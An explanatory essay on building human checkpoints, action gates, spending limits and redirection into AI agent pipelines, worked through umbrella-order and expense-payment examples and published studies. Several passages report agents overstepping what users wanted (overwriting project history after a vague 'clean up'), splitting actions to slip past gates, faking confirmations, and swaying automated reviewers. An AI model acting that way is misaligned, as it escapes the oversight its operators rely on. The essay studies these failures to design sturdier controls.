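# Building human checkpoints and redirection into AI decision pipelines

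## What it means to control a decision while it is being made

A decision pipeline is a sequence of steps that turns an input or a request into a decision or an action, with AI doing some of the steps. Insurers use such pipelines for reimbursement claims, welfare agencies for fraud detection, and retailers for stock orders. People can control a pipeline while it runs by setting limits on it, approving or rejecting individual steps, or changing the course of the work, or they can let it finish and review the result. Acting early takes people's time and slows the work, but waiting reduces what they can still change, to a degree that depends on the case.

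### One stock order

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a warehouse system in which an AI component determines that a product needs reordering. A second AI system may then pick the supplier and schedule the transport, or ordinary software or human clerks may carry out the order. Herrmann argues that in each case a person must be able to review the order before it proceeds and adjust its timing or quantity.

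Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Flowr*, describe a prototype of such a pipeline, which they developed with a large supermarket chain. It consists of six agents, an agent being an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to complete a task. One forecasts demand for each product at each store. Another compares the forecast with the stock on hand. A third calculates quantities, weighs suppliers by quality, reliability and price, and drafts the purchase order, which a fourth sends to the supplier. The other two plan deliveries to the stores and watch for exceptions. A supply chain manager reviews forecasts, approves purchase orders and validates delivery plans. Each of these is a checkpoint, a planned point at which the pipeline hands a proposal or result to a reviewer before going on. (A reviewer can also be a program. In Flowr it is a person.)

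Suppose a festival organiser buys all of a store's umbrellas, and the pipeline's forecast for next week jumps from 300 to 900. A manager who sees the forecast and knows about the festival can correct that one number, and the pipeline will use it to set the quantity, supplier and delivery slot. If she sees only the finished purchase order, she can still cut 900 to 300, but the pipeline may have picked the supplier for its price on large orders, in which case the supplier needs to be chosen again too. Once the order has gone out, her options depend on whether the supplier will accept a cancellation, and after delivery the store has 600 more umbrellas than it needs.

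| When a person acts | What she can do | What she can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Set a constraint, such as a maximum order value or a list of permitted suppliers | Any order that would break the limit; a bad order inside the limit goes through |
| At a checkpoint after the forecast | Correct the forecast | Quantity, supplier, delivery, the order itself |
| During the run | Redirect it, for instance by adding news of a strike at a supplier | The remaining steps; finished steps may need repeating |
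| After the last step, before the order goes out | Approve, edit or reject | The whole order, with some repeated work |
| After the order has gone out | Audit past orders, or hear an appeal from a store or supplier | Later orders; this one only if the supplier agrees |

A constraint is a limit that people set, before or during a run, on what the system may access, do, spend or decide. Redirection means changing the goal, plan, data or rules of a run already under way without abandoning it.

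The harm in the last row depends on whether the mistaken order was too large or too small. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model in which each period's profit is *p* × (units sold) − *h* × (units left over), where *p* is the margin on a unit and *h* is the cost of holding one for a period. Leftover stock carries over to the next period, but unmet demand is lost. So 600 spare umbrellas cost 600*h* in the first week and less each week as they sell, and if an audit finds the mistake, the business can limit the damage by shrinking the next order. If the order was too small, finding the mistake in an audit recovers none of the missed sales.

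### Review before and after the result takes effect

Post-hoc review happens after the pipeline has finished, and it includes two activities with very different powers. A final review happens before the result takes effect, so the reviewer can still stop the result from taking effect. An audit or an appeal happens afterwards, when the order has gone out or the loan applicant has received the refusal.

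Baum and Laux (2026) make the same distinction in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They count control as real-time if a person can act before a particular output takes effect, however long she takes. If decisions wait in a batch until someone checks them on Friday, they consider this real-time control with some latency. A weekly review of the logs of decisions already in force can change only what the system does in future.

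Published descriptions often fail to distinguish review before a decision takes effect from review afterward. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* defines its subject as checkpoints where experts review decisions before they take effect, but one of its examples is human review of loan decisions when applicants appeal a rejection they have already received. Flowr has a similar problem. Bandara and colleagues promise that no supplier order goes through without explicit human validation, but in their account of the ordering agent, the purchase order goes to the supplier agent for transmission and to the manager for approval "simultaneously". Unless the supplier agent waits for the manager's answer, she may be approving an order that the supplier already has.

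Conflicting uses of the word "intervention" make matters worse. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data protection regulator, uses "human involvement" for a person's part in making a decision and "human intervention" for a review that someone requests after a solely automated decision about them. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, a law firm's summary, stresses that involvement has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. In the design literature, "intervention" usually means a change made while the process is still running.

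A screen with an "approve" button can also hide the difference between an approval requirement, which Baum and Laux call a gate, and a veto window, which they call a switch. With a gate, nothing goes out until the manager agrees; with a switch, the order goes out at noon unless she objects. An older scale of automation levels puts these next to each other, at levels 5 and 6, as if the second were just slightly more automatic. But if the manager is off sick, the gate leaves the shelves empty, while the switch lets the order for 900 umbrellas go out.

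However, an approval can be a gate without being useful. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which applies Baum and Laux's scheme, holds that a gate that people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". This claim rests on definitions rather than measurements, and it probably goes a little too far, because even a bored approver might notice an order for 90,000 umbrellas. The claim is still a good reason not to assume that an approval is a check.

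Constraints differ from all of these because nobody reviews the individual order. Baum and Laux suggest that constraints may remain workable for agents that act too fast, too opaquely or at too large a scale for anyone to react to each action. But the people who set the limits have to anticipate the problem, and a cap of 1,000 units would not prevent the one with the umbrellas.

### Intervention as a temporary change

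The idea of designing for occasional interference with an automated process goes back to *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017). They had physical systems in mind, such as a car that parks itself. If the driver sees small children coming, he or she can pause the manoeuvre until they have passed, and the car then carries on. *From Interaction to Intervention* (Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling) extended the idea to organisational routines that normally run automatically or according to a plan. Herrmann's later work adds decisions that a system makes case by case, and sorts interventions into six levels.

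| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects an outcome; decision-making resumes when new information arrives or a deadline passes | Delays a single order until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Rejects or modifies the decision in the current case | Changes the quantity or timing of a reorder |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the current case | Enters rules under which certain goods lose their priority handling |
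| 4 | Changes parameters or rules to explore the effect on the current case | Has a route planner avoid one route, to see whether goods travel faster at rush hour |
| 5 | Changes parameters or rules for certain types of future case | Delays certain types of order until a supplier has updated its warranties |
| 6 | Influences several interdependent cases, with an eye to side effects | Holds one order until a court decides a precedent, although other deliveries depend on it |

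Herrmann orders the levels by mental effort, by which he mainly means planning. At level 1 the person only has to decide when to resume. At level 4 she has to watch what her change does and adapt it, at level 5 the feedback arrives late, and at level 6 the cases affect one another. He gives an example in which one situation allows interventions at several levels. A system warns that a factory pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates. The operator can ignore the warning (level 1) or raise the threshold at which fluctuations count as a defect (level 3). She can also check whether the new threshold would have suppressed old warnings that proved correct (level 4).

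A user can stop an order outright at level 1 by rejecting it, so a higher level does not mean more power. The levels can also overlap. In one of Herrmann's examples for level 2, a user enters data about an emergency into the warehouse system, which fits his description of level 3 at least as well. Redirecting a run under way corresponds most closely to level 3, while level 5 looks more like a constraint that expires.

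An intervention's expiry date is essential to the concept. An emergency stop ends the process, and restarting may be slow and awkward, so people put up with faults or work around them instead of pressing the button. Herrmann's example is the brake assistant in trucks, which can brake needlessly when cars cut in from a slip road. Some drivers switch it off there and forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time, and the assistant would signal when it was active again.

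Permanent reconfiguration is at the other end. Herrmann explains it with an office coffee machine. Someone who turns the knob for a stronger cup has intervened if the next cup comes out as usual, and has reconfigured the machine if the next cup is also stronger. Frequent interventions of the same kind suggest that the system should be reconfigured. A manager who corrects the umbrella forecast once has intervened, but if she has to correct it for every festival, somebody should add the festival calendar to the forecasting data.

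Herrmann drew on action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan and process feedback, to derive the six levels, but he did not test them empirically. He reports that no one has yet systematically designed a complete intervention interface, and that only single features exist, such as the party button on a heating system. He expects laboratory studies to be difficult because interventions respond to exceptional problems that researchers cannot reproduce on demand. The taxonomy works well as a checklist of what a designer could offer, but we don't yet know whether people would use levels 4 to 6 competently under time pressure, with forty other orders waiting.

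### Who takes part

"Participatory" control can mean that the operator, a domain expert or the person affected takes part, and these people hold different powers.

The operator runs the pipeline and can usually pause it, approve its steps and redirect it. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people an organisation assigns to oversight can disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system. With AI agents, the operator is often the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between user and overseer, because agents ask for approval from the same person who wanted the task done.

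A domain expert judges the substance of a case and may have no authority over the system as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example in which a radiologist overrides a single AI reading and corrects the report, a clinical lead can suspend use of the tool, and a governance committee can restrict it to certain patient groups. A buyer who knows the umbrella trade is in the radiologist's position, since she can correct the number but can't switch off the forecasting agent.

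The person affected might be a small farmer who loses a regular order because of a supplier score. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes expert users, who interact with a system to improve its decisions, from decision subjects, who need a way to appeal. An appeal normally begins after the decision. The ICO lists rights to make representations, obtain human review and contest the outcome. It adds that an organisation's own spot checks do not count as this kind of review, because the affected person did not ask for them. A checkpoint also does not remove the need for an appeal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) cites the view of Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, from Australian submissions, that people should have a right to human review even when a person made the final decision with AI assistance.

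Some authors want affected people involved earlier. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) draws on a definition of contestable AI as open to human intervention throughout its lifecycle. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) recounts work on child-welfare algorithms that included social workers, affected parents and officials. But participating in a system's development gives a parent no say at a checkpoint in her own case. *The Right to AI* (2025) says it is contested whether such participation shifts any decision-making power.

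### Kinds of evidence

Cost models calculate where a checkpoint pays for itself, given assumptions about error rates, the cost of a review and the detection rate (the share of real errors that a reviewer catches). They cannot show that these assumptions hold in an actual warehouse.

Experiments without people can run thousands of cases under identical conditions. Baek and colleagues tested several ordering methods on 1,320 simulated inventory problems. A conventional formula alone had a normalised profit score of 0.445, compared with 0.538 for a language model that could override the formula's recommendation. Such a test measures the automated system well but leaves out the human reviewer. Similarly, tests of redirection that use scripted or simulated guidance can show whether an agent follows a correction, but not whether a person would have noticed that one was needed.

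Baek and colleagues had 69 volunteers play three inventory problems in a classroom. Participants who saw the model's recommendation and reasoning and then decided every order themselves scored 0.534 on average. When the model placed the orders and participants could give written guidance every four periods, the average was 0.464, compared with 0.482 for the same system without human guidance (the margins of error of these last two overlap). In this game, then, participants did better when they decided each order, and occasional guidance brought no visible gain. Baek and colleagues caution that better models or better channels for guidance could narrow or reverse the gap. The score also counts only sales and holding costs, so it leaves out the wage a firm would have to pay someone to review every order.

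Records of deployed systems show what people do when the work is real and repetitive, but they tend to contain what is easy to log, such as the approval rate, the share of requests that a reviewer accepts. A rate of 95 percent could come from an excellent pipeline or from a reviewer who has stopped reading. Public cases and laws show which powers people formally hold and how particular failures unfolded, often in more detail than any experiment. They don't show how often the same failures happen where no court or journalist has looked.

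## Setting limits, approving plans and approving actions

A manager who wants a say before the umbrella order goes out can set limits once and let the pipeline work within them. She can also ask for plan approval, where she edits, accepts or rejects the proposed steps before any work begins. Or she can put an action gate on a particular action, such as sending the order, so that the pipeline holds it until she approves. She knows least about the order when she sets limits and most when she reviews an action at a gate, but gates also interrupt her most often.

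### Limits that a person approves once

One approval can cover many actions, which helps most when the actions are frequent and alike. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry laboratory in which an AI agent decides which samples to measure next. A plate held 28 small samples, most of them attempts to make a dye with different chemicals, and the agent had to find the one with the most product.

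1. The researcher registers the plate, so that the system knows what each sample contains.
2. The agent turns the researcher's request into a set of limits: the objective, the samples it may measure, the measuring method, the volume to inject and the maximum number of injections (one injection is one measurement).
3. The researcher sees the limits on a card and clicks "Approve" or "Deny". A separate switch lets the agent operate the instrument at all.
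4. The agent submits a sample. Software checks that the sample is on the approved list and not already in the queue, that the method matches the approved one, and that the budget has not run out. A second program, on the computer that controls the instrument, checks that the instrument is free and the queue has room.
5. When the result arrives, the agent analyses it and picks the next sample without asking again.

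In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. An action gate on every submission would have required someone to be available 13 times.

The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One refusal stopped the agent from making a measurement before the researcher had switched it on, and two stopped the agent from creating a second set of limits for the same experiment. The other nine were due to duplicate requests, a full queue and other users of the instrument. None of the 12 involved a forbidden sample, an unapproved method or an exhausted budget. The agent seems to have had no reason to exceed those limits, so this campaign is a weak test of whether they would stop an agent that had one.

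The researcher changed the limits once. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new maximum went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. The campaign ended up using exactly 20 injections. Another 12 injections took place outside the campaign, 11 of them before its approval, and did not count towards the maximum. People will sometimes have good reasons to change the limits they set, and they will bypass the approval step if that is the only way to do it.

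A limit can also change how an agent works well before the agent reaches it. Liu and colleagues replayed the stored measurements to the same agent with different budgets. With 28 injections, enough for every sample, the agent went through the plate in order and reached the best sample at its 21st injection. With tighter budgets, it picked the more promising samples first and typically found the best one around its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. They ran the 28-injection case only once, so the difference may partly be luck. Still, the person setting the budget may be choosing a search strategy without realising it.

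The main weakness of constraints is that an error in the approved limits passes every later check. The laboratory's software checks whether a request fits the approval, not whether the experiment is hazardous. The agent also drafts the limits that the researcher approves, so they can contain a misreading of the original request. An emergency stop is provided for cases that nobody foresaw, but Liu and colleagues never tried it during the physical campaign, and it would not interrupt an injection already running.

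In this laboratory the agent can reach the instrument only through the checks. A simpler option is to write the limit into the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to obey. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) tested three language models on cases in which a written policy determined whether to act or to ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the two types of case, was between 97.3 and 100 percent, and the few errors under plainly worded policies were all unnecessary questions. Those cases were short and mostly synthetic, and no one was trying to trick the model. A written instruction might be enough for a cap on umbrella orders, but a cap in the ordering software takes little more effort and works even if the agent misreads the instruction.

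### Plans that people can edit

Plan approval makes sense when a person knows something about the task that she forgot to mention or did not realise the agent would need. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. When a user types a task, a coordinating agent asks a question if the task is unclear. It then shows a plan as a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. If the user asks for recent papers to be collected in a spreadsheet, the first step is for the web agent to search for the papers and note their details, and the second is for the coding agent to write the file.

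The user can edit the steps directly, describe a change in a message or ask for a new plan. After each round the system shows the updated plan, and no step runs until the user presses a button or types "accept". If the system needs a new plan partway through, the user must approve that plan too.

Mozannar and colleagues expect four benefits from this:

- **Resolving ambiguity.** The user notices a misunderstanding before the agent spends minutes or hours on the wrong task.
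- **Using what the user already knows.** Someone who asks for a laptop charger may know that only the manufacturer's own site sells the official one, while the agent plans to look on Amazon. The request was clear, but the user has a better way of carrying it out.
- **Better planning.** In some fields the user is simply better than the agent at breaking a task into steps.
- **Oversight.** The user knows what is supposed to happen and can follow progress step by step, so she can watch the agent less closely.

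They present these as hypotheses. The first two are easy to believe, because corrections take more effort when more work has already been done. The oversight benefit is less convincing, because watching the agent less is safe only if it sticks to the plan and the plan mentions whatever might go wrong.

How much a user decides by approving a plan depends on how much the plan can express. Magentic-UI writes its plans in ordinary sentences, which anyone can read and change. Mozannar and colleagues also considered the opposite extreme, writing the plan as a computer program. A program for ordering umbrellas could state exactly what to do if the first supplier has only 200, the second delivers late and the third charges double, but most store managers could not read it. A sentence such as "order the umbrellas from the best available supplier" is easy to read because it leaves out these details,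 which the agent decides after the user has accepted the plan.

The plans also tend to be short. In automated tests, the median plan had two steps on three of four sets of tasks, and a single step can involve many clicks on a website. Our manager would probably approve a plan to forecast demand and then order the stock, because there is nothing wrong with the plan and the mistaken 900 does not exist yet. Plan approval is therefore better at catching a wrong approach than a wrong number that turns up later.

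People seem to have more to say about plans than about single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it presents and 3 percent of its individual permission requests. The difference doesn't necessarily mean they catch more errors in plans. Rejecting a plan may just be the easiest way to ask for a change, and a plan involves more matters of taste than a command to list some files.

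### Gates in front of single actions

At an action gate, the manager sees the actual supplier, price and quantity before the order goes out. But an agent may take hundreds of small actions during a task, so the designer has to decide which ones need approval.

Magentic-UI sorts actions in two stages. The developer first labels each type of action by whether a person could undo it:

| Developer's label | Example | What happens |
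|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user approves or disapproves |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The action runs |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model judges whether the user must approve |

The middle class of actions exists because the same click can open a menu or pay for a pizza. A fixed rule would have to stop all clicks or none, whereas a model can consider which button is being clicked. But whether the user is asked for approval then depends on another AI system's judgement. If that model mistakes a payment button for a harmless one, the user never learns that there was anything to approve.

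*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate with a different default. Rules first block dangerous actions, further rules then allow low-risk ones, and everything else goes to a person. If the designer forgets a type of action, a person has to review it, but it doesn't run unseen. This makes the review queue longer, and the paper warns that people who get too many prompts begin to approve by reflex. It proposes sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Categories that are too coarse make the gate stop safe actions, but making them too fine leaves somebody with a very long list to maintain.

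A deployed system shows more clearly how much a designer gains or loses by letting a model do the sorting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate where a program usually does the reviewing. Fixed rules allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo later, and actions that only read files. Most other actions go to a fast model that errs on the side of blocking. If the model flags an action, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning step by step.

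| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in the company's own everyday use, and the second from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. On 10,000 harmless actions, the second look cuts needless stops from about 850 to about 40, but it more than doubles the share of misses. The better setting depends on the task. Most people would accept the 40 stops for edits to a draft, but they might prefer the 850 for payments. When an action is blocked, the agent usually tries a safer route, and the system turns to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

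Gates can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. An agent that orders 100 umbrellas nine times could pass a gate that would stop a single order for 900. Anthropic tells its model to treat a chain of commands as one action, and to judge a script by what it will do when it runs. That helps with commands that arrive together, but it wouldn't help with nine orders spread over a week. A constraint on the weekly total is a simpler way to handle those.

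### What should trigger a stop

Designers have proposed several other criteria besides reversibility. The table applies five of them to the stock order.

| Trigger | The pipeline stops when | It lets through | It stops needlessly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The supplier accepts no cancellations | A bad order that the store could cancel, if nobody looks in time | Every routine order from a strict supplier |
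| Scope | Nobody asked for this order | A bad order that the request does cover | A sensible extra step that the request didn't mention |
| Confidence | The system reports that it is unsure | A confident mistake | A correct order with a low score |
| Cost | The order or the run exceeds a spending or time limit | An order that is too small, or several that each stay under the limit | A large order before a week of rain |
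| Novelty | The order looks unlike earlier ones | A mistake that recurs every week | The first order for a new product |

**Reversibility.** Pochampally's benchmark contains pairs of short scenarios that are meant to differ in one feature, such as whether an agent deletes a file permanently or moves it to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. Making an action irreversible reduced the share of trials in which models went ahead by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are rough because some pairs accidentally differed in other ways too. With differences that large, models will apply the instruction "ask before doing anything irreversible" differently. A developer's fixed labels are cruder, but they stay the same when the company switches to another model.

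The models were much stricter about scope. When the user's instruction no longer asked for the action, all ten models became less willing to act, by 78.3 to 100 points. But in 8 of the 12 pairs, a majority of the three computer science students who provided the human judgements would still have gone ahead. Three students can't settle what users want in general, but their answers suggest that a strict rule about scope will annoy some people.

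In real use, the boundary of a request is often vague. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had recognised the danger but read too much into the user's consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The opposite error is to ask again about something the user has already settled, which *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, counts as over-asking. To avoid both errors, the system needs to record exactly what the user approved and for how long, not just that they approved something similar earlier.

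**Confidence.** *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for how agents contact people, has the agent ask for help when its confidence in its next action falls below a threshold. This directs attention to the doubtful cases only if agents can recognize them, and agents are bad at that. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded at 22 percent of their tasks predicted a success rate of 77 percent. A 70 percent threshold applied to the average prediction would send hardly any of those failures to a person. The agents tended to tell successes from failures somewhat better before starting a task than when reviewing the finished work, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

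*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports a related problem in data analysis. A supervising agent rated conclusions drawn by other agents, and its ratings should have matched how the conclusions varied when the analysis was repeated. The rank correlation between the ratings and this variation was only 0.34 when the data contained a real pattern (1 would be a perfect match in order, 0 none). It fell to 0.18 when the data contained only noise, which is when an analyst most needs a warning.

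Even with honest confidence scores, a threshold for human review can't be finely adjusted. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that the amount of review changes in steps, because moving the threshold has an effect only when it crosses a confidence level that the system reports. If a model reports only 80, 90 or 95 percent, moving the threshold from 82 to 88 changes nothing, but moving it from 88 to 92 may double the reviewers' work. The paper also found that assuming more capable reviewers can backfire, because the optimisation then chooses a lower threshold and the system handles more cases alone, less reliably.

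Limits on **money and time** are easy to measure and leave little room for dispute. *A2H* also has the agent turn to a person when it gets stuck in a loop or exceeds a maximum number of steps. Some evidence supports using time as a warning sign. When Magentic-UI worked on a set of web tasks without a user, its successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its unsuccessful runs took 237. But a time limit takes effect only after the agent has spent the time, and it misses quick mistakes. Similarly, a spending limit won't catch an umbrella order that is too small.

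**Novelty.** *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software built around agents, suggests that the coordinating program should call for a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. Such a rule would catch a jump from 300 umbrellas to 900, but it would miss a forecasting error that has inflated every order since January, because the inflated orders would look normal. There is little evidence for this trigger, and how well it works would depend heavily on the baseline the program uses.

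It also matters whether the software or the agent applies the trigger. *Agent-Native Applications* describes both checkpoints fixed in advance by the application's specification and questions that an agent raises when it is uncertain. Pochampally's results are a reason not to rely on the agent's questions alone. All ten models asked the user less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged the same action without carrying it out. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a designer who tests an agent by asking it "would you check with the user here?" will probably overestimate how often it checks in practice. If an order over £5,000 must always go to the manager, the ordering software should hold it regardless of the agent's output.

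### What the reviewer sees and can change

Magentic-UI's gate lets the user answer only yes or no, and some participants in a small study asked for a third answer. Neither answer works well when the supplier is right but the quantity is wrong, because saying yes buys 600 umbrellas too many and saying no leaves the agent to guess what the manager disliked.

Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *AgentClick*, built a review screen for agents that normally run in a terminal, the text window programmers use. In a terminal, the agent's reasoning, its logs and its proposals all arrive in one stream, and a user who wants to change one sentence of an email has to type out an instruction. AgentClick opens a browser page suited to the type of work:

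| Under review | What the person sees | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | All steps as cards, labelled by type, before any of them runs | Edit, reorder or remove steps; add a constraint to one step |
| Code | The command, an explanation, the affected files, and each change within its file | Approve some changes and not others; comment on a line; ask for a partial rewrite |
| An email | The original message and the drafted reply | Edit, delete or rewrite single paragraphs, with a reason; confirm sending |

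In one AgentClick demonstration, an agent planned to train an image-recognition model. In the terminal, it asked which of two software frameworks to use but didn't show the steps that would follow. On the AgentClick page, the user saw the whole plan and added requirements to save the model at regular intervals and make full use of the hardware. The agent then carried out the plan with both additions. If the user could only have approved or rejected the plan, they would have had to either go without these requirements or discard a plan that was mostly fine.

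For a purchase order, a comparable screen might show the new quantity next to last week's sales, the reason for the jump, the total price and the cancellation deadline, and let the reviewer edit the quantity. *A2H* similarly calls for any request to a person to say why the agent is asking, what has happened so far and exactly what it needs. That last item matters because an "approve" button is a poor way to answer a question like "now or tomorrow?" In Pochampally's tests, "yes, go ahead" led to the action in 97.5 percent of cases when the agent had asked only for permission, but in only a third of cases when it had asked about timing.

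It is harder to decide how much of the agent's own explanation to show. AgentClick puts a plain-language explanation next to each command, and few users could judge the command without it. Anthropic, by contrast, removes everything the agent wrote about its reasons before its automated reviewer sees the action, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer was worse at spotting actions that overstepped when it also saw the agent's messages and tool output. A person may react differently from a model, but a plausible sentence such as "demand for umbrellas has tripled" could easily reassure a busy manager. The screen should at least show the sales figures the agent based it on.

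A correction can also affect more than the reviewer intends. When a user of AgentClick edits a text and gives a reason, the system stores the reason and applies it in later sessions. In another demonstration, the user asked for a lighter tone with emoji, and the agent used the same style in its next reply, to a different email, without being told. This saves repeated work if the user always writes that way, but it would be unwelcome if the next email were to a lawyer. In Herrmann's terms, the user meant to intervene once but reconfigured the system. AgentClick lets users inspect and edit what the system has stored, but they have to think to check. A choice between "only this time" and "from now on" next to the edit would show users the difference when they make the correction.

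AgentClick is easy to install because it consists largely of written instructions telling the agent when and how to submit its work for review, so nobody has to change the agent's code. But the pause seems to depend on the agent following those instructions, whereas the laboratory's agent cannot reach the instrument without going through the pause. Some models rarely ask once they are working on a task, so I would not rely on AgentClick to hold payments or deletions for approval.

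Zhuang and colleagues accurately call their demonstrations illustrations, not a controlled user study, and the same description fits most of the designs above. A working system shows that a design is feasible, for example that an agent can wait for an edited plan or that software can check each laboratory request against an approval. It cannot show that people will set the right limits, read the plans or notice one bad order among forty good ones, and a manager whose screen offers six ways to correct an order may still approve every one.

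*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states. To find out whether they are, it recommends recording how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen showed them the consequences. It also recommends having someone check a sample of their decisions, and testing reviewers more directly by slipping harmless but clearly wrong proposals into the queue and blocking them before they take effect. For the umbrella pipeline, that would mean sending the manager an order for 900 on a dry Tuesday, with the connection to the supplier switched off, and seeing whether she changes the number.

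## How a pipeline pauses, resumes and changes course

A reviewer's answer has an effect only if software holds the action until she answers and then carries out the action she approved. The runtime, the program that runs an agent by passing the model's requests to tools and returning the results, does both. When the model outputs a request for a payment, the runtime makes the payment, so the runtime is also the place to stop it.

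### One expense payment

Suppose an employee claims £180 for a night in a hotel and an agent processes the claim. Three documented systems contain most of the parts needed to pay it safely. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide to a commercial workflow service, uses an expense claim as its main example. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, describe an open-source framework for personal agents. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain*, describe an agent that builds dashboards from a company's data and needs approval before it runs a real query. Put together, they suggest this sequence:

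1. The agent proposes a call to the payment tool, with the employee's account, the amount and the claim number as arguments. The runtime checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form.
2. The runtime records the proposal and computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if the tool or any argument changes.
3. The runtime stores a saved state, a copy of the run from which it can resume later. Wu and colleagues' runtime writes to a temporary file first and then swaps it for the old one, so a crash in the middle can't leave half a file.
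4. The reviewer receives the request, which carries a unique number. In SemaClaw it appears as a message with "approve" and "deny" buttons in the user's chat app, or on a web page. Several agents may be waiting at once, and the number gets each answer to the right one.
5. The reviewer approves, rejects or changes the payment.
6. If she approved it, the runtime compares the fingerprints, makes the payment once and marks the approval as used. If she rejected it, the runtime cancels the payment and passes her answer to the agent, which can propose something else.

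The agent doesn't have to keep running between steps 4 and 5. LangChain's *Interrupts*, part of the documentation for the agent framework LangGraph, explains that LangGraph saves the state when the agent pauses and waits indefinitely. A later process can load the state by its identifier and continue.

### A gate and an instruction

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses both instructions and gates. With "tool guides", a company adds text to a tool's description, for example that hotel claims above £150 need a manager's consent. The model reads the text but might not follow it. With "tool approval", the system scans the code the agent has written and, if it finds a call to a listed tool, halts the run until someone approves. It does this even if the model has misread the rules.

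However, a gate can stop only the actions that pass through it. A scan of the code might miss a call that the code assembles indirectly. LangGraph lets developers close that gap by putting the pause inside the payment tool itself, but this wouldn't help if the agent could also open the company's bank account in a browser. SemaClaw may have a similar gap. It asks for consent before calls to external tools and lets internal ones run without it, on the grounds that internal tools cannot affect outside systems. But Zhu and colleagues include "outbound message delivery" among the built-in tools that need no approval, and a message to the wrong person does have an effect outside the system.

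The runtime also needs a rule for what to do when one of its own safeguards fails. In Wu and colleagues' system, the run stops if the approval check or the saving of state fails, but continues if the audit log fails. That seems reasonable for dashboards, but for payments a company might prefer to stop when the log fails too, because otherwise money could leave the account with no record in the log. In a controlled test, the system handled all ten faults as specified, including a failure to save state and a change of arguments after approval. The person who built the system also chose the faults, so the test doesn't show that the safeguards would survive an attack or an unexpected failure.

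### Tying the approval to one action

If a reviewer approves "use of the payment tool", her approval covers both a £180 payment to the employee and a £1,800 payment to somebody else. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that an agent can reuse any approval that names a run, a tool or a session instead of the exact arguments. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed production systems that ask for approval during a run and found that most ask about every command or call, but some attach the approval to the tool instead of the literal command.

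Wu and colleagues bind each approval to a fingerprint of the tool name and its arguments. Before computing the fingerprint, the runtime strips out any field the model could use to fake a confirmation, and it adds the real confirmation itself after finding a matching approval. It then deletes the approval whether the call succeeds or fails. In one of their tests, an approved query failed because it contained an invalid table identifier, and the agent had to request approval again for the corrected query. This is tedious for a small correction, but the runtime can't distinguish one from a query for different data. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, uses a similar single-use permit that is used up even if the tool fails.

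An exact match between approval and action doesn't help if the reviewer misunderstood the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* notes that if the agent writes the text on the screen, the reviewer approves a description rather than the action itself. The screen might mention a hotel refund for the employee while the arguments contain another person's account number. The runtime can avoid this by filling in the payee and amount on the screen from the arguments.

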